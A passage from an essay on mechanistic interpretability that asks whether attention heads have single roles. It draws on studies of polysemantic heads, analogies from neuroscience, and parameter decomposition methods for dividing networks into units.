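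Such heads appear to be common in GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an attempt to survey every head in the model. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary. The researchers took the ten features that each head contributed to most and judged whether they were related. All ten were closely related in only about a tenth of the heads, which suggests that about 90% do at least two different tasks. The researchers checked the result for one head in layer 10 by ablation, without using the autoencoder. That head both copies digits and helps to predict base64 (a way of encoding data as letters and digits) at the end of web addresses.

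The 90% depends on human judgements about which features are related, and the researchers warn that they may have missed patterns visible only at a more abstract level. With ten features per head, just one misleading feature would also make a head look polysemantic.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined individual heads of Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger model from Anthropic. Earlier work had found that one of these heads helps measure the length of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the head also connects the pieces of long words that the model reads as several tokens, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the pieces of years, such as "1" and "776". These three behaviours accounted for most of what the team saw the head do.

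When Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most, each of the three behaviours formed a separate cluster. This counts against uniting the last two as "joins the pieces of something that was split", though they treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, not a test. The behaviour with years also had a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the analysis of single examples had shown. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

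### One general job or many narrow ones

Another head in the same model may have a single role, although it first appears polysemantic. An earlier study found that it picks the answer to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues saw it behave similarly when the model was about to name the sentiment of a passage, or when two speakers alternated in a dialogue. In every case they examined, the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it.

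The features involved were different each time. The one for "about to answer a multiple-choice question" was never active together with the one that marks relevant sentiment. Luger and colleagues therefore asked whether the answer-selection head has one behaviour or many that follow the same template. They found that its key weights map different varieties of "this is the relevant content" features close together, even though these features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. When they ran the same analysis on the head that handles years, they found only features about years. They think the answer-selection head probably has a single role, but they aren't fully convinced, because they had no description precise enough to check against new examples.

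This comparison is a better criterion for whether a head has one role than the wording of the role. If two inputs are similar under the head's own weights, that is a reason to describe its response to both in the same way. Researchers don't need to agree on a vocabulary to apply this criterion, but they still have to decide how similar the inputs must be.

A third head shows that a successful test on narrow prompts can mislead researchers about a head's role. Luger and colleagues tested it on 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country when one of them didn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. Yet on ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples did not fit this pattern, and some had nothing to do with places.

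Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found the same problem with neurons. They chose a neuron in the last layer of BERT and read the sentences that activated it most. The sentences seemed to have something in common, as though the neuron stood for one concept. When they repeated this with sentences from another source, they found a different pattern. They trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of possible English sentences that any standard collection of text covers. They advise testing every such claim on several datasets.

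This result complicates the consistency requirement, because when two datasets suggest different concepts for one neuron, both concepts may be wrong. Each may only reflect the sentences in its dataset, and the neuron may encode something more complicated.

Measurements across a whole model also suggest that few heads specialise completely. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorts the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, measured on passages from four novels, by the operation it serves. It excludes attention to *sinks*, positions that absorb attention without carrying much content. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention. This is weaker evidence than the case studies, because a head with one role can spread its attention over several of these categories, and a small share of attention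 can have a large effect on the output.

The number of heads with several roles determines how much researchers can learn from a conflict. Suppose there is a 30% chance that at least one of two explanations is wrong about a shared head, and a chance $m$ that the head really does have different roles on the two tasks. If these possibilities are independent and either one always produces a conflict, then

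$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{conflict}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + m - 0.3m}$$

A conflict raises the probability of an error from 30% to 81% when $m$ is 10%, but only to 32% when $m$ is 90%. The estimate that 90% of GPT-2's heads do several tasks suggests that a conflict between explanations of very different tasks is poor evidence that either is wrong. It is not an estimate of $m$, however, because two similar tasks may well use the same behaviour of a head, even if the head has others.

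### The same dispute about brain regions

Neuroscientists were arguing about whether a brain region has one role before anyone looked for circuits in transformers. Brain scans show the same region active during many tasks, and researchers who study different tasks have given it different names.

Cathy Price and Karl Friston (2005) argued that a region's label should fit every task that engages it, which is the one-role rule applied to the brain. For example, some researchers had named an area towards the back of the left hemisphere for its response to written words, but it also responds when people name pictures. Price and Friston proposed a broader label, sensorimotor integration. The obvious objection is that a label this broad fits almost any region, just as "passes on information from the position it attends to" fits any attention head. Their best reply is that an abstract label is still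 informative as long as it can be used to predict which new tasks will engage the region and which won't.

Russell Poldrack (2006) examined the opposite inference, from activity in a region to the mental process that a person is using. Neuroscientists call this *reverse inference*, and its strength follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{process} \mid \text{active})}{P(\text{no process} \mid \text{active})} = \frac{P(\text{active} \mid \text{process})}{P(\text{active} \mid \text{no process})} \times \frac{P(\text{process})}{P(\text{no process})}$$

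*Dead Salmons* lists reverse inference (inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region) among the problems that brain imaging had to face, because individual neural systems don't each serve a single function. If a region were active in 80% of tasks that involve reading and 40% of tasks that don't, seeing it active would only double the odds that someone was reading. A researcher makes the same inference by concluding that a model is copying because a known mover head is active on a new task. This activity is still weak evidence, and researchers can judge how weak by measuring how selective the region or head is. In a network, they can also patch the head to test directly whether the model is copying.

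Michael Anderson (2010) argued that reuse is a basic principle of brain organisation. On his account, existing regions acquired new uses as the brain evolved, so most regions take part in very different kinds of tasks, and tasks differ mainly in how the regions work together. He distinguished a region's *working*, the operation it performs, from what the brain uses it for. This distinction offers the most promising defence of Premise 3, because it allows a component to look different on two tasks while doing the same thing. GPT-2's induction heads, for example, could have the same working when they continue a repeated sequence and when they point to a repeated name.

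One can object that reuse shows only that a region takes part in many tasks, not that it performs the same operation in each. Anderson's evolutionary argument partly answers this, since a region is worth reusing if it already does something the new task needs. Training a transformer is different because gradient descent adjusts the weights for all kinds of text together. It could as easily put two unrelated operations into one head from the start, and the heads that complete acronyms or connect years suggest that it sometimes does.

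Contextualists such as Daniel Burnston deny that a brain region has one function independent of the task. A standard example is the visual area MT, which textbooks associate with motion. It also carries information about depth, and what its activity represents seems to depend on what the person or animal is looking at. A defender of fixed functions can reply that context is another input, so a single function of stimulus and context covers every case. The contextualist can answer that this function can only be described by listing what the region does in each context, which makes it a set of alternative roles rather than one.

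Evidence from neural networks narrows this argument without settling it. Learning and chemical signals can change what a brain region computes from one occasion to the next, but a trained attention head's weights are fixed, and researchers can feed it any input they like. The contextualist therefore can't say that the head's function changes with the task, only that no short description covers that function. Researchers can examine that claim one head at a time.

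### Features as units

If a head has three jobs, one response is to stop treating the head as the component. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* explains that a head can be the wrong unit because it takes part in several computations, or because it shares a single computation with other heads. In the second case, a researcher who looks at the heads separately may be unable to make sense of any of them. The paper adds that the question is hard to settle in language models because nobody knows what the underlying features and computations are.

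The features of a sparse autoencoder are the most common alternative. A feature that is active only on years seems to have one role by construction. But with a larger dictionary, the autoencoder may replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, an effect called *feature splitting*. In the extreme case, the autoencoder could have a separate feature for every passage in its training data.

Each feature would then have a perfectly simple role, and no two tasks would share a feature. The consistency requirement would rule out nothing, because explanations of different tasks would never describe the same unit. Either-or roles have the same effect, because they are complicated enough to remove any conflict between explanations. The trade-off that Li and Subramani found between whole components and smaller units is a milder version of this problem.

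### Decomposing the weights

A newer group of methods divides up the network's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers, $\theta$, and look for lists of the same length that add up to it:

$$\theta = \sum_c P_c$$

Each $P_c$ is a *parameter component*, which can include weights from several heads or layers. Because $\theta$ can be written as a sum in endless ways, they add two requirements. On any one input, as few components as possible should be enough to reproduce the network's output, and each component should be as simple as possible, which they measure roughly by how many independent directions its weight matrices act on. These requirements come from the principle of minimum description length, according to which the shortest description of the data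 is the best. They note that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network would be accurate but needlessly long.

The method trains the components by estimating which ones matter for each input, adding up only those, and adjusting them until their sum gives the same output as the whole network. It recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models. But every component was as large as the network itself, so the method needed a lot of computation, and it worked for only a narrow range of settings.

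*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation required by splitting each weight matrix into simple pieces of the form $u v^{\top}$, which read from one direction and write to another. For each piece and each input, a small network predicts a *causal importance* $g$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by a random number between $g$ and 1, which leaves it unchanged if $g$ is 1 and can remove any fraction of it if $g$ is 0. The output has to stay the same whatever the random numbers are, while a penalty pushes every $g$ towards 0. A piece can therefore count as unimportant only if the network's output doesn't depend on how much of it is kept.

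This method had also been tested mainly on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied an improved version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. As well as using random numbers, the improved version searches for the combination of unimportant pieces whose partial removal does the most damage. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 on average mattered at any one position in a text. When the team allowed between half and four times as many pieces as in the main run, the number in use stayed about the same, with no sign of feature splitting.

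In the attention layers, heads can be poor units for assigning roles. One head in the second layer attends mostly to the previous token, and researchers would usually label it a "previous token head". Bushnaq and colleagues found that one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights together draw attention to recent tokens. Both pieces extend over several heads, so the role belongs to the pair rather than to any single head. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect.

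### A limit inside the method

The search for worst-case removals also acts as a consistency requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate its purpose with a fake decomposition that has one made-up component for every text in the training data, each built to give the right output on that text alone. It would reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly and reveal nothing about how the network works. To exclude it, they require that explanations of different texts still hold when someone combines them. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sets of components that explain the outputs on texts $x_1$ and $x_2$, then

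$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

where $f(x \mid S)$ is the output on $x$ when only the components in $S$ are present. The made-up components fail because each one interferes with the others' texts. Some of the string-editing circuits that Mondorf and colleagues merged would fail too.

Either-or roles appeared even here. In some runs, a single piece took part in two unrelated computations, one when its input pointed strongly along the direction it reads from and the other when the input pointed the opposite way. Such a piece is as simple as any other by the measure of directions, so that measure could not exclude it. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on how often each piece matters. If a piece matters fully at $n$ positions in a batch of text and not at all elsewhere, the penalty is proportional to

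$$n \log_2(1+n)$$

Suppose one piece does two unrelated jobs, each at a different set of 100 positions. It is needed at 200 positions in total, and its penalty is about 1,530. Two separate pieces, each needed at 100 positions, would have a combined penalty of about 1,332, so the method favors splitting the piece. If both halves of the piece were instead needed at all 200 positions, splitting it would double the penalty to about 3,060, and the piece would stay whole.

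This is one possible justification for a limit on roles. The penalty doesn't depend on an English vocabulary or on which tasks a researcher chose. But the researchers still have to decide how heavily to weigh it against accuracy, and they acknowledge that they have no principled measure of how simple a computation is. They offer their penalty as one option that worked well enough.

The decomposition is also only approximate. When the team kept only the pieces the method had marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. Searching for damaging removals among the unimportant pieces changed the model's predictions moderately after 20 steps, with a KL divergence of 0.83, but the divergence reached 40.2 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal. The team expects that a better method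 could be much more robust, though it doesn't want complete robustness, because a determined search can exploit random noise in parts of the network that are effectively idle.

### Choosing a division

If heads are the units of explanation and two explanations give the same head conflicting roles, a researcher can either reject one explanation or accept that the head has two roles. If the units can change, the researcher can also split the head and assign each role to a different part. The researcher can then keep both explanations, and the conflict rules out only the division of the network into heads.

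The requirement then works as a way of comparing divisions. Let $r_u$ be the shortest role that fits unit $u$ on every task, and let $U(x)$ be the set of units that matter on input $x$. One way to write the cost of a division $\mathcal{D}$ is

$$\text{cost}(\mathcal{D}) = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{D}} K(r_u) + \mu \cdot \underset{x}{\text{mean}} \sum_{u \in U(x)} K(r_u)$$

The first term is the length of a full list of roles. The second is the average length of an explanation of one input, with $\mu$ as its weight.

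If each behaviour of the head that handles line breaks, split words and years takes ten words to describe, the whole head adds 30 words to the list and 30 to the explanation of any input on which it matters. Splitting it into three units is better because the list stays the same length and each explanation needs only ten of those words. If a mover head that copies whatever it attends to also takes ten words to describe, it should stay whole. Splitting it into units for names, colours and objects, at 12 words each, would increase its contribution to the list from 10 words to 36 and to each explanation from 10 to 12. Both conclusions hold for any positive $\mu$, but closer cases would depend on its value.

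A circuit is roughly the set of units that matter on the prompts in question, so fixing the units leaves less freedom in choosing the circuit and moves much of the uncertainty to the choice of units. Braun and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders don't seem to find a canonical set of features, and weight decomposition has its own settings to choose. To group their pieces into larger components, Bushnaq and colleagues had to decide how to trade off the number of components against their complexity, and they say they did not tune this carefully. Two ways of dividing a network into units could both pass every test and still differ on which tasks share a unit. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that one must first accept that networks larger than toy models have definite mechanisms.

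Luger and colleagues describe a more direct test for a single head. A researcher would replace the head with several new ones, each reproducing one of its behaviours, and check that together they do what the original did. For the head with three behaviours, removing the replacement that handles years should leave line breaks and split words unaffected. If the mover heads could not be divided in this way into one part for names and another for colours, that would be better evidence for a single role than any description that fits both tasks.
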